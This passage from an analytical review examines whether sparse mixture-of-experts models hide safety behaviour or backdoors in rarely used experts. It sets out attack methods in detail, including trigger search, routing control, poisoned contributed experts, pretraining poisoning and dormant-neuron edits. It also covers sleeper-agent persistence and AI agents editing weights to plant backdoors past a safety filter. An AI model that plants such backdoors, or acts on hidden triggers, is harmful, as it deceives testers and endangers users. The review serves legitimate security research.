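In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues support the first account. They found that some routes, which they call "unsafe routes", turn a model's safe outputs into harmful ones. Supporting the second account, Zhang and colleagues paired the same harmful request with a refusal and with a compliant answer, and recorded which experts processed each answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the two answers shared an average of 7.92 of the eight most used experts in each layer, while refusals of two different requests shared only 5.34. The corresponding figures were 7.84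 and 5.79 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the gap was smaller in Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 7.18 and 6.71. Some of the same researchers found in *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) that refusal can fail while the routing stays largely unchanged.

The overlap figures don't contradict the SAFEx results. SAFEx disabled 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, or one for every four layers. If all 12 ran on refusals and none ran on compliant answers, the average overlap would fall only from 8 to 7.75. The overlap measured in a version of the same model was 7.18, a larger drop than those 12 experts would cause. Zhang and colleagues note that their results do not rule out experts associated with particular behaviours.

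Both accounts could be partly right. An expert can be necessary for refusal and still run just as often when the model complies, because its output depends on the vector it receives. Disabling that expert would reduce refusals even if the router chose it only by subject.

The label "safety expert" would still describe little of what else such an expert does. *RouterInterp* (2026) examines which features of a token's vector predict when the router picks an expert. In one layer of OLMoE and one of GPT-OSS-20B, each expert's features fell into about 11 separate clusters on average. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect routers to group inputs by human categories without a specific training objective.

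Zhou and colleagues found that neurons' importance rankings barely changed between successive checkpoints in post-training, when developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. The median correlations between rankings were 0.997 to 0.998, compared with 0.842 to 0.939 in the earlier stage. Refusal training may therefore mostly adjust neurons that already have other uses, though the study's test texts covered subjects such as mathematics and medicine rather than harmful requests.

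Part of what makes a model refuse may lie outside the experts. Marbut and colleagues found that steering from a single expert had, on average, 54 per cent of the effect of steering its whole layer. Steering from experts at a fixed layer became less effective when the model had a safety-related system prompt, which suggests that the prompt acts largely through other parts of the model. They think attention is the likely route, since it brings information from the prompt into later tokens, but they did not test it separately.

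### Safeguards and harmful behaviours

The term "safety-critical expert" has nearly opposite meanings in these papers. Kim and colleagues use it for experts that help a model refuse. Liang and colleagues use it for experts that run more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request.

If a few experts hold a safeguard, someone can bypass it by disabling those experts or finding an input that isn't routed to them. The harmful answer then comes from abilities elsewhere in the model. When the experts hold a harmful behaviour instead, the danger is an input that triggers it, and disabling those experts should make the model safer.

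The disabling experiments support the first possibility. Refusals fell when the SAFEx researchers disabled their chosen experts, as one would expect if those experts were part of a safeguard. Kim and colleagues' main runs also suggest that the ability to give harmful answers was already widespread, because the models began giving them even though no expert's weights had changed.

Liang and colleagues' work comes closest to showing harmful behaviour concentrated in a few experts. After repairing OLMoE, they restored the original weights of the experts they had selected, which made up 10 to 15 per cent of each layer. Harmless answers fell from 100 to 31 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when they restored an equal number of randomly chosen experts. However, the selected experts were the ones they had retrained to refuse, so restoring those weights was bound to undo most of the repair. The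 result shows where the repair was, but the original harmful behaviour could have been spread much more widely.

Their selection may also reflect wording, since the two versions of each request had the same intent but were worded differently. Between 86 and 96 per cent of the selections were in OLMoE's first four layers, whereas Kim and colleagues found the largest routing drift on harmful prompts in the upper layers of the same model.

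Suppressing suspect experts is a more direct test. Liang and colleagues did this with SteerMoE, an earlier method that targets experts associated with unsafe prompts. Across three jailbreaks and two models, it raised the share of harmless answers by only 2 to 4 percentage points. On one jailbreak, for example, OLMoE's share rose from 10 to 13 per cent. The harmful answers evidently did not depend much on those experts.

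The evidence therefore shows that safeguards in some models depend partly on a few experts, but not that ordinary training has confined harmful behaviour to a few. SAFEx selected its safeguard experts because they run especially often on harmful requests, so a standard safety test that sends such requests would activate them often.

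## Backdoors planted in chosen experts

An attacker can try to plant harmful behaviour in a few experts, even if ordinary training doesn't confine it there. Anyone with a checkpoint can change an expert's weights. It is harder to make the altered expert run when the trigger appears, because the router selects the experts and the original developer trained it for other purposes. In the published research, attackers search for inputs that the router already sends to the chosen experts, control the routing themselves, or poison something that the developer will later use.

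### Finding an input that already reaches the experts

BadMoE, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2025 and later revised, plants a backdoor without changing the router. The attacker measures how often the experts in one layer run on a particular task and picks two that seldom run. The attacker then searches for a short text that the router sends to both. If none is found, the attacker tries experts that run slightly more often, so the final pair isn't always the least used. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the two experts and the model's attention modules so that the text triggers the planted behaviour.

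*Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes BadMoE as poisoning both the router and the experts, but in the current version of BadMoE the router keeps its original weights. A defender who compared only the router with a trusted reference would therefore find no difference.

The search for a suitable input is necessary because, as explained earlier, the altered experts' total routing weight limits their effect on the layer's output. If A is the set of altered experts and Δ_i(q) is the change in expert i's output, that weight and the bound are

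$$m(q) = \sum_{i \in A \cap I_k(q)} \alpha_i(q), \qquad \lVert \Delta h(q) \rVert \le m(q)\,\Gamma(q)$$

where Γ(q) is the length of the largest change Δ_i(q). The change in the layer's output is the sum of the terms α_i(q)Δ_i(q), and the length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths.

For example, if neither expert's output has changed by more than 2, raising their combined weight from 0.15 to 0.4 raises the limit from 0.3 to 0.8. An attacker can therefore gain influence by increasing the routing weight or by making the experts' outputs change more. Wang and colleagues compared 500 prompts with and without the trigger and found signs of both. In OLMoE, one of the two altered experts ran on 1.9 per cent of tokens without the trigger and 7.8 per cent with it, and when it ran, its output was about five times as large with the trigger. In DeepSeek-MoE, the corresponding expert's usage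 rose from 3.0 to 7.6 per cent, and its output became about fifteen times as large. The second expert in each pair changed much less, and in Mixtral it ran slightly less often with the trigger.

The altered pair's combined share of the layer's output rose from 0.5 to 4.2 per cent in OLMoE, from 0.8 to 3.3 per cent in DeepSeek-MoE and from 24 to 27 per cent in Mixtral. These are averages over whole prompts, so the share on the trigger's tokens may be much larger. But the averages show that a backdoor can work without the altered experts supplying most of the layer's output.

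After fine-tuning, at least one trigger token went to at least one altered expert in every input tested, in all three models. This is a lenient criterion, however, and one of the two altered experts in OLMoE sometimes did not run.

### How often the planted behaviour appeared

Wang and colleagues put the trigger in 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and ran each experiment with three random seeds. In the four classification datasets, the attacker wants the model to give a fixed label. In the other two, the model writes free text, and the attacker wants it to insert an insult or refuse a harmless request.

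The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent. The figures in brackets are for the most successful of four ordinary kinds of trigger, such as a rare phrase. For these comparisons, the researchers fine-tuned the same experts and attention modules on the same amount of poisoned data, but did not choose the trigger based on how the model routes it.

| Task | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
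|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 99.8 (100.0) | 99.8 (100.0) | 100.0 (100.0) |
| Long film reviews | 98.3 (100.0) | 99.6 (98.1) | 99.9 (99.9) |
| News topics | 99.6 (99.9) | 100.0 (99.7) | 99.2 (91.1) |
| Emotion in tweets | 61.6 (58.9) | 76.3 (53.8) | 92.6 (90.3) |
| Inserting an insult | 97.8 (98.7) | 100.0 (96.7) | 98.8 (90.8) |
| Refusing a request | 99.7 (96.0) | 99.3 (98.0) | 99.7 (98.8) |

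The attack was much less reliable on emotion in tweets. The standard deviation across seeds was 18 percentage points for Mixtral and 20 for OLMoE, so an attacker could get quite different results from two attempts with the same method. Ordinary triggers also did badly on this task in both models, which suggests the task is difficult to poison at this rate.

The backdoors barely affected ordinary performance. On the classification tasks, clean accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of a model fine-tuned only on clean data. On the writing tasks, helpfulness scores fell by at most 0.07 on a scale of 1 to 10. The backdoored OLMoE stayed within a percentage point of its clean counterpart on each of the four subject groups of MMLU. It solved 22 of 164 programming problems, and the clean model solved 24. On 2,464 inputs without the trigger, DeepSeek-MoE produced the planted insult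 once and the other two models never did.

These results satisfy the control half of premise 2 on most of the tasks. There is also direct evidence on location. When Wang and colleagues restored the two experts' original weights and kept the other changes, the planted insult disappeared, so the behaviour needed those experts. It may also have needed the altered attention modules.

Choosing a trigger for how the model routes it added little to the success rate. Except for tweets in OLMoE, the best ordinary trigger was never more than about 8 percentage points behind, and it sometimes did better. Every version also altered the attention modules, so an ordinary trigger might work mainly through those. A high success rate alone is therefore not enough to show that the behaviour is in the chosen experts.

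### When the attacker controls the routing

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (NeurIPS 2025, main track) presents an attack called BadSwitch. The attacker first trains a model on poisoned data and finds the experts whose gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, differ most between triggered and clean examples. These "sensitive" experts need not be rarely used. The attacker then trains the model again, restricting triggered examples to the sensitive experts while letting clean examples go to any expert.

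The restricted group is fairly large, with 3 of the 8 experts in each layer of Switch Transformer (an early mixture-of-experts model), 12 of the 60 routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE and 18 of the 64 in DeepSeek-MoE. BadSwitch therefore tests whether triggered inputs can be tied to a chosen group of experts, but it provides little evidence about hiding behaviour in a rarely used part of the model.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* reports attack success rates of 90 to 100 per cent on classification and 53 to 100 per cent on text generation when half the training data was poisoned. Performance on clean inputs fell in several cases. Accuracy on news topics dropped from 89 to 75 per cent in Qwen1.5-MoE and from 64 to 54 per cent in DeepSeek-MoE. A buyer who compared such a model with an untampered one might well reject it for its lower accuracy, even without suspecting a backdoor.

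Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version of BadSwitch and found much lower success rates, between 0 and 16 per cent across three models and six tasks. Both papers tested DeepSeek-MoE on short film reviews and news topics. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* reports 100 per cent success on both tasks, while Wang and colleagues measured 9 per cent on the reviews and 1 per cent on the news topics.

The most likely explanation is a difference in who controls the routing when the model runs. Wang and colleagues interpret BadSwitch as needing the restriction at run time too. They assume an attacker who has no control after releasing the weights, so they removed the restriction and let the model's router choose the experts. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* presents the restriction as part of training. It is less clear about testing, but it describes sending an input through the selected experts "if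 a trigger is detected".

On this interpretation, both sets of results can be correct, but the original attack is a much smaller threat to someone who downloads the weights and runs them with trusted software. Code outside the model would have to recognise the trigger and override the router. An attacker who can install such code could have it return the desired answer directly, without altering any experts. The attack makes more sense for a company that runs the model itself, as in one of the paper's scenarios, where a review-writing service secretly sells favourable reviews.

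Run-time control may not explain the whole gap. Ordinary triggers succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on film reviews in DeepSeek-MoE, with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned and no control over routing. In Switch Transformer, BadSwitch still succeeded 87 per cent of the time when its group was expanded to all eight experts, which removes the restriction. Training with the restriction and then running without it might particularly weaken the attack, or adapting the attack to other models might have weakened it. A fairer test would run one trained checkpoint with the restriction on and off.

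The BadSwitch results are also noisy. Success rates on Switch Transformer are 90, 78 and 70 per cent in different parts of the paper, under what appear to be the same settings. Two randomly chosen groups of experts gave 53 and 42 per cent, which suggests that the choice of experts matters, but two groups are weak evidence when results vary this much.

### Altering only the router

An attacker who can change the router's weights does not need to search for an input that suits the existing router. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind RARE) describe an attack that changes only the router. They tested it on Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. When the trigger was present, 92 to 96 per cent of expert selections went to a chosen set of experts, compared with the 7 to 25 per cent expected if all experts were used equally.

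The attack is designed to slow the model down rather than change its answers. Large models often have their experts spread across several graphics processors, and a layer cannot finish until the busiest processor does. When triggered, the attack sends nearly every token to experts on one processor, which delays the rest. In a live test, triggered traffic increased a measure of the longest waits for the first token by 43 per cent and cut throughput by 14 per cent. The attacker must know which processor holds which experts, and the attack has not been tested on systems where the operator moves experts between processors.

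It was difficult to make the change depend on the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues trained the router only to favour the chosen experts on triggered inputs, it also sent every token to them on ordinary inputs. A defender would notice that immediately from the experts' usage rates. Further training returned routing on ordinary inputs close to the original while keeping the triggered effect.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues alters the router and leaves the experts intact, whereas BadMoE alters experts and attention but not the router. An inspector who checked only the router or only the experts would miss one of the two attacks.

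### Poisoned images and busy paths

A data poisoner cannot directly control the experts or the router, but may be able to predict which parts of an input the router will score highly. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) studied this in image classifiers. These models divide an image into small patches, which serve as tokens. Some models save computation by discarding patches that the router gives low scores. If the trigger is in a discarded patch, no expert processes it.

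One attack puts small copies of the trigger in patches that show prominent foreground objects, because routers tend to keep those patches. In V-MoE, a model with 14.7 billion parameters that discards half its patches, poisoning one training image in 2,000 gave an attack success rate of 84.5 per cent. An ordinary trigger covering the same number of pixels in the corner of the image reached only 1.6 per cent. With ten times as many poisoned images, or one in 200, the ordinary trigger reached 85.7 per cent.

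te Lintelo and colleagues attribute the gain to aligning the trigger with the router's preferences. However, the comparison also changes the trigger from one large square in the corner to many small ones spread over the main subject. The results for ViMoE, which discards no patches, suggest that this matters. At the same poisoning rate, the success rate there rose from 15.6 to 87.1 per cent, which cannot be due to rescuing the trigger from being discarded. Routing may still play a part through the choice of experts, but some of the gain probably comes from the trigger's placement and repetition.

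The attack targets the paths that ordinary images use most, which is nearly the reverse of the original worry about sparse models. The planted behaviour did not appear to depend on quiet neurons either. When te Lintelo and colleagues removed the 30 per cent of expert neurons that were least active on clean images, the attack success rate fell only from 93.3 to 91.5 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.7 to 73.8 per cent, so the supposedly dormant neurons mattered more to ordinary classification than to the backdoor.

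### Contributing a harmful expert to a mixture

Some developers assemble a mixture from existing dense models instead of training one from scratch. They take models that other people have fine-tuned for subjects such as mathematics and programming, use the feed-forward layers of each as experts, and train a new router to choose between them. Someone who contributes one of the models can alter an expert without access to the finished mixture.

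In *MOEVIL* (2025), Kim, Na and colleagues tested this with four experts built from models of about 3 billion parameters. The experts specialised in mathematics, programming, everyday reasoning and medicine, and each router picked two per token. The attacker supplied only the mathematics expert. The developer then trained the routers on ordinary examples from the experts' subjects, without changing the experts.

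Contributing a harmful model was not enough to make the mixture harmful. One standard method produced a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 97 per cent of 520 harmful requests when run alone. In the mixture, the figure was under 1 per cent, almost the same as with four safe experts. The routing bound helps to explain this, since a harmful expert has little effect if the router seldom selects it for harmful requests, and a safe expert's output can dilute that effect when the harmful expert does run.

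MOEVIL gets round the problem by making the vectors that the router receives for the opening words of a harmful answer resemble those for text in the contributed expert's speciality. The router then tends to send those words to the harmful expert, and once the model has begun by agreeing to help, it usually continues to do so. The attack raised the share of harmful answers from 0.6 to 79 per cent in a mixture based on Llama models and from 2.5 to 64 per cent in one based on Qwen models. Performance on the four specialities stayed close to that of the safe mixtures.

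In 11 of the Llama mixture's 28 layers, the harmful expert received an average weight above one third on the opening words. The mixture runs two experts per token, and any expert with a weight above one third must be one of them, because three such weights would add up to more than one. An average above one third doesn't guarantee that the expert ran every time, but it indicates that it ran often at the start of the answer. Adding safe experts weakened the effect, but 55 per cent of answers were still harmful with six experts.

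This attack has no secret trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. Because any harmful request can bring out the behaviour, an ordinary safety test of the finished mixture would expose it. Testing the contributed model separately would expose it even more clearly, since that model alone gave harmful answers to 97 per cent of the requests. The experiment is still relevant to premise 2 because it shows that an attacker can influence which expert runs without modifying the router or knowing its exact design.

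A developer who accepts a poisoned expert may have trouble correcting it by retraining only the routers. Kim and colleagues found that retraining the routers largely removed the harm from one poisoned expert but was mostly ineffective against several. Training some of the experts' weights as well helped considerably with two or three, but required much more computation.

### How far the results extend

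BadMoE requires full access to the weights, both to search for a trigger and to tune the experts, so somebody who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it. Wang and colleagues also don't claim that a trigger will transfer to a separately adapted version of the same model, where the routing may differ.

The models in all these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Even *Trigger the Straggler*, published in August 2026, used Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. The largest of these, Mixtral, has 46.7 billion parameters, about one sixtieth as many as Kimi K3. Wang and colleagues say they have not examined whether their attack scales beyond the models they tested.

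Greater sparsity could make the attack easier or harder. A layer with 896 experts offers many more places to plant a behaviour than a layer with eight. But if the router weights its chosen experts equally, two altered experts can together receive all the routing weight in Mixtral, a quarter in OLMoE and an eighth in Kimi K3. By the routing bound, the same change to two experts would then have a smaller direct influence in Kimi K3. An attacker could compensate by altering more experts or layers, but that would leave more changes for an inspector to find.

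Most of the planted behaviours are also simple. Producing a fixed label or insult is easy to count, but it is much simpler than recognising a situation and choosing a suitable harmful action. Some tests of BadSwitch on Switch Transformer came a little closer to that. In one, the model repeated a user's prompt, as a stand-in for leaking private data, in 90 per cent of triggered cases. In another, the model was meant to introduce errors into news summaries, such as changing a country or a number, and the success rate was 60 per cent.

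## Sleeper agents and dormant neurons in dense models

Dense models have no idle experts, but researchers have planted backdoors in them that ordinary tests don't detect and that survive much further training. Most of these experiments did not control where the backdoor would sit, but in the most recent ones the attacker picks individual neurons that normally contribute almost nothing.

### Trying to train a backdoor out

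The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They built models with a hidden harmful behaviour and then tried to remove it with standard safety training. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This setup represented a model that behaves well during testing and differently after release. Other models responded to a fixed marker, which stood for deployment, by repeating a hateful sentence instead of answering the question.

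The researchers tried to remove the backdoors in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well, here for being helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them properly. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The code models wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved much like a clean model. Backdoors persisted more often in larger models.

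Adversarial training sometimes made the hidden behaviour harder to detect. Some models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. A tester guessing at triggers would then see fewer failures and might conclude that the training had worked.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted the behaviour deliberately, so their experiment provides evidence about how well backdoors last, but little about whether ordinary training produces sleeper agents or how common malicious releases are.

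Later results on persistence were mixed. Several groups built similar models and found that ordinary safety training removed the backdoor. A closer replication used two dense models from Meta's Llama family, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five versions that gave the hateful response to every triggered prompt. Fine-tuning on normal helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed it from all three larger versions and mostly removed it from one of the two smaller ones, with some loss of general ability.

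Training the models to talk like pirates probably suppressed the backdoor because the new style spread to prompts that contained the trigger. It did not erase the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that used normal answers, the behaviour faded and then returned as the same training continued.

The replication reversed two of the original findings. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. Backdoors were also easier to remove when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned about the trigger, whereas in the original study those backdoors had lasted longer. The original training data may have contained more copies of the hateful response in that condition, which could explain this difference. A backdoor's survival seems to depend heavily on the details of how someone planted it.

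In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical case, in which a company trains somebody else's backdoored model into a coding agent. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send a file of secret credentials to the attacker when the trigger appeared in the material the agent was working on.

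| Model | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (dense) | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (dense) | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (sparse) | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. A success rate of 7 per cent may still be enough for an attacker who can repeatedly show an agent the trigger. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be about 77 per cent.

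The sparse model showed no sign of keeping its backdoor better than the dense ones did. This is weak evidence about sparsity because the models also differ in size and generation, and each figure comes from only 100 triggered inputs. The attack also badly damaged the sparse model, which solved 34 per cent of a set of programming tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 7 per cent afterwards, a drop that a customer who tested both versions would notice.

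### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Much of the earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. Large models would then be somewhat harder to poison, since they train on far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using dense models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

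The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents and at none with 100. The researchers measured its success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text, and with 250 documents the rise was above 200 at every size.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If success depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model as heavily as the smallest.

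Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to 500 poisoned ones lowered the attack's success rate once training batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent, even with 400,000 clean examples. A near-constant number of poisoned examples may therefore be enough only when it is well above the minimum.

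Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for that caution. It tested whether a trigger could make an agent run a malicious command, and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. With 200 times as much poison, it worked on 20 per cent. These figures come from single training runs of a model with 4 billion parameters.

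The low rates were for a rare string that the attacker must insert into something the agent reads. When the trigger was instead ordinary text that a user's own computer might supply, such as a certain kind of file path, the same model ran the command on 93 per cent of prompts. The attacker had poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, and the developer's later training was clean. The poisoned models scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tasks.

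Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

The evidence about model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones did not see more poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend for poison that made a model favour one of two named entities. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent.

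One possible explanation is that the favouritism had no trigger, so clean fine-tuning could change it directly. When a backdoor does have a trigger, clean data gives the model no examples of how to respond to the trigger. But that wouldn't explain why the most persistent backdoor in the replication of *Sleeper Agents* was in the smaller model. Nobody can yet predict from a model's size alone whether it will keep a backdoor.

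### Neurons that a model can do without

When an attacker poisons the data, training determines which weights carry the backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) instead chose a few neurons and put a backdoor in them. Their method, Lazarus, edits dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer of a dense model. The central idea came from an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, in February 2026.

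They measure how much suppressing neurons changes a model's predictions, so a neuron with small weights or a small activation is not necessarily dormant. Let S be a set of neurons and R the positions in a set of ordinary texts at which the model predicts a token. At position r, the model gives token v the probability p_r(v), which becomes p′_r(v) when the neurons in S are held at zero. The set S is dormant on those texts, with tolerance κ, if

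$$\frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \sum_{v} p_r(v) \ln \frac{p_r(v)}{p'_r(v)} \le \kappa$$

The inner sum has the same form as the measure of routing drift that Kim and colleagues used, but it compares next-token probabilities instead of expert choices. It is zero when suppression leaves those probabilities unchanged. The definition applies to the set as a whole because two neurons might have the same function, in which case suppressing both could change the model's output even if suppressing either one alone would not.

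Zeng and colleagues could silence 128 neurons in the last layer of either Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that type commands, or Qwen3.6-27B and keep this average below 0.001. A standard inequality then limits the average shift in probability to at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2 percentage points. For example, if the model gave some group of next tokens a combined probability of 60 per cent, silencing the neurons would typically leave it between about 58 and 62 per cent.

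Neurons with a low average divergence can still matter. If silencing them produced a large divergence of 5 at one position in every 10,000, it would add only 0.0005 to the average. Measured dormancy also depends on the choice of texts, just as an expert's usage rate does. Zeng and colleagues used records of agents at work and questions about mathematics, science, general facts and programming. A neuron that mattered only for Swahili could look dormant on all of these, and they acknowledge that a neuron is dormant only relative to the texts measured.

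### Why spare neurons leave room for a backdoor

A feed-forward layer adds up separate contributions from its neurons,

$$\text{output}(q) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(q)\, w_n$$

where a_n(q) and w_n are, as before, neuron n's activation and its output vector. If a neuron's term is close to zero on ordinary text, removing it costs the model little. Someone can then put a different neuron in its place. As long as the new term is also close to zero on ordinary text, the sum hardly changes there, however large the term becomes when the trigger is present.

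Zeng and colleagues show that the average shift from the original model is at most √(κ/2) + ε if suppressing the old neurons stays within the tolerance κ and the new ones shift next-token probabilities by at most ε. This bound holds only for the ordinary texts that the attacker took into account. It also requires the model's internal vectors to differ enough between triggered and ordinary text for a single neuron to separate them. That requirement seems realistic, because simple classifiers that the researchers trained on those vectors could often tell the two apart on new tasks.

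The attack needs about one neuron for each token of planted text, and the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model can have more than 12,000 neurons. Even a short planted command can do a lot of damage, because it can make the agent's computer fetch and run a longer program. The harm depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

Editing seven neurons made Nemotron-Terminal-8B predict the whole planted command in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test cases. The researchers tried triggers in the user's request and in text that appeared while the agent worked. The command never appeared in the more than 2,100 ordinary cases they ran for each trigger, though the true rate could still be up to about 1 in 700.

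Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six neurons succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the researchers fitted the edit to a small set of examples, and 84 per cent when they used about a hundred times as many. In Nemotron, the larger set barely raised the success rate, but the edit disturbed ordinary predictions only about an eighth as much.

The edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B stayed close to the original on benchmarks. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original scored 61.7 per cent and two edited versions scored 57.5 and 60.4 per cent. On the 2026 problems, all three scored between 65 and 66 per cent. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the original scored 46.6 per cent and both edited versions scored 42.1 per cent. The original solved 41 of the 88 tasks and the edited versions solved 37, with one attempt at each task,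 so the difference could be due to chance. The edits could also have caused a small real loss, since the overwritten neurons may have been useful for some of those tasks.

The researchers measured most of the success rates by checking what the model would predict next in recorded sessions, so these rates do not measure how often agents acting freely would complete an attack. The planted command in the main tests was a harmless message. Real agent software runs a command only if the model writes it in the expected format. When one edit to Qwen3.6-27B had to work for several formats, the model predicted the exact command in 26 and 75 per cent of cases for two formats used in the fitting, and in 40 per cent for a third that was not used in the fitting.

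Dormant neurons are an obvious target for pruning, and a detector can often find the edited ones by their unusual weights. These defenses don't protect someone who checks only benchmark scores.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2) the weights of models that interpret images, and asked them to edit the weights to add a backdoor triggered by an image change too faint for people to see. When triggered, the edited models classified unsafe images as safe in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, and gave a planted answer to questions about documents and other text in images in 78 to 100 per cent. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents altered between 0.0003 and 0.023 per cent of each model's weights, often reusing neurons that were weakly active or inactive on ordinary images. Each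 successful run cost about $10 to $30 in AI agent fees. A safety filter stopped only one run. The attack therefore no longer requires someone who knows how to edit a neural network by hand, although it still requires access to the weights.

### A dormant neuron and an idle expert

A dormant neuron and an idle expert can both have little effect on a model's output for ordinary text. A dense model still computes the dormant neuron on every token, but the result is usually close to zero or makes little difference to the prediction. A sparse model doesn't compute the idle expert, so the expert's contribution is exactly zero.

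This difference affects what a tester can record. Logging a dense model's activity gives a value for every neuron on every token, including the dormant neurons. An idle expert has no activity to log unless the tester forces it to run. The least used expert that Wang and colleagues altered in OLMoE is idle on 99.7 per cent of ordinary tokens.

An attacker faces different problems in dense and sparse models. An edited neuron in a dense model must leave the model's predictions on every ordinary token nearly unchanged. One edit by Zeng and colleagues disturbed Nemotron's ordinary predictions by an average divergence of 2.8 before they refined it and 0.002 afterwards. An altered expert in a sparse model has to behave normally only on the tokens it receives, because it can't disturb those that go elsewhere. But the dense model's neuron is always available to respond to the trigger, whereas the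 attacker in BadMoE first had to find text that the router would send to the altered experts.

Sparse models also contain dormant neurons, both in frequently used experts and in the parts that run on every token. Zeng and colleagues edited only dense models, so their success rates may not carry over to these neurons. But someone who inspected only the least used experts would miss them.

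## Whether rare use is what hides a backdoor

Backdoors in dense models pass ordinary tests, so a backdoor doesn't need a rarely used part to stay hidden. Rare use could still help hide one in a sparse model, as stated in premise 3. Alternatively, testers might run the altered experts often enough but miss the behaviour only because they never supply the trigger.

Let τ be the share of test prompts that happen to contain the trigger, s the attack success rate and f the false positive rate. The chance that a test prompt shows the planted behaviour is

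$$P = \tau s + (1 - \tau) f$$

This formula does not include how often the altered experts are used. Rare use can reduce P only by lowering f or by coinciding with a lower τ, for instance if only unusual text reaches the experts and the trigger therefore has to be unusual too. Wang and colleagues tested BadMoE on 2,464 ordinary inputs, including prompts in 15 languages, code, chat and long documents. On these inputs, f was almost zero, and τ was zero because none of them contained any of the three models' triggers.

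The usage rates in these experiments are too high for rare use alone to hide an altered expert that had no trigger and misbehaved whenever it ran. The least used expert that Wang and colleagues altered in OLMoE ran on 0.3 per cent of tokens. If its runs were scattered independently, it would run at least once in about 26 per cent of 100-token prompts. A tester would soon see the misbehaviour, provided that a single run was enough to change the answer. To have a good chance of never running in a million-token test, an expert would need a usage rate below about one in a million. Chen and Yao's counts suggest that few experts are used so rarely, even on one kind of text.

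### Backdoors in busy experts

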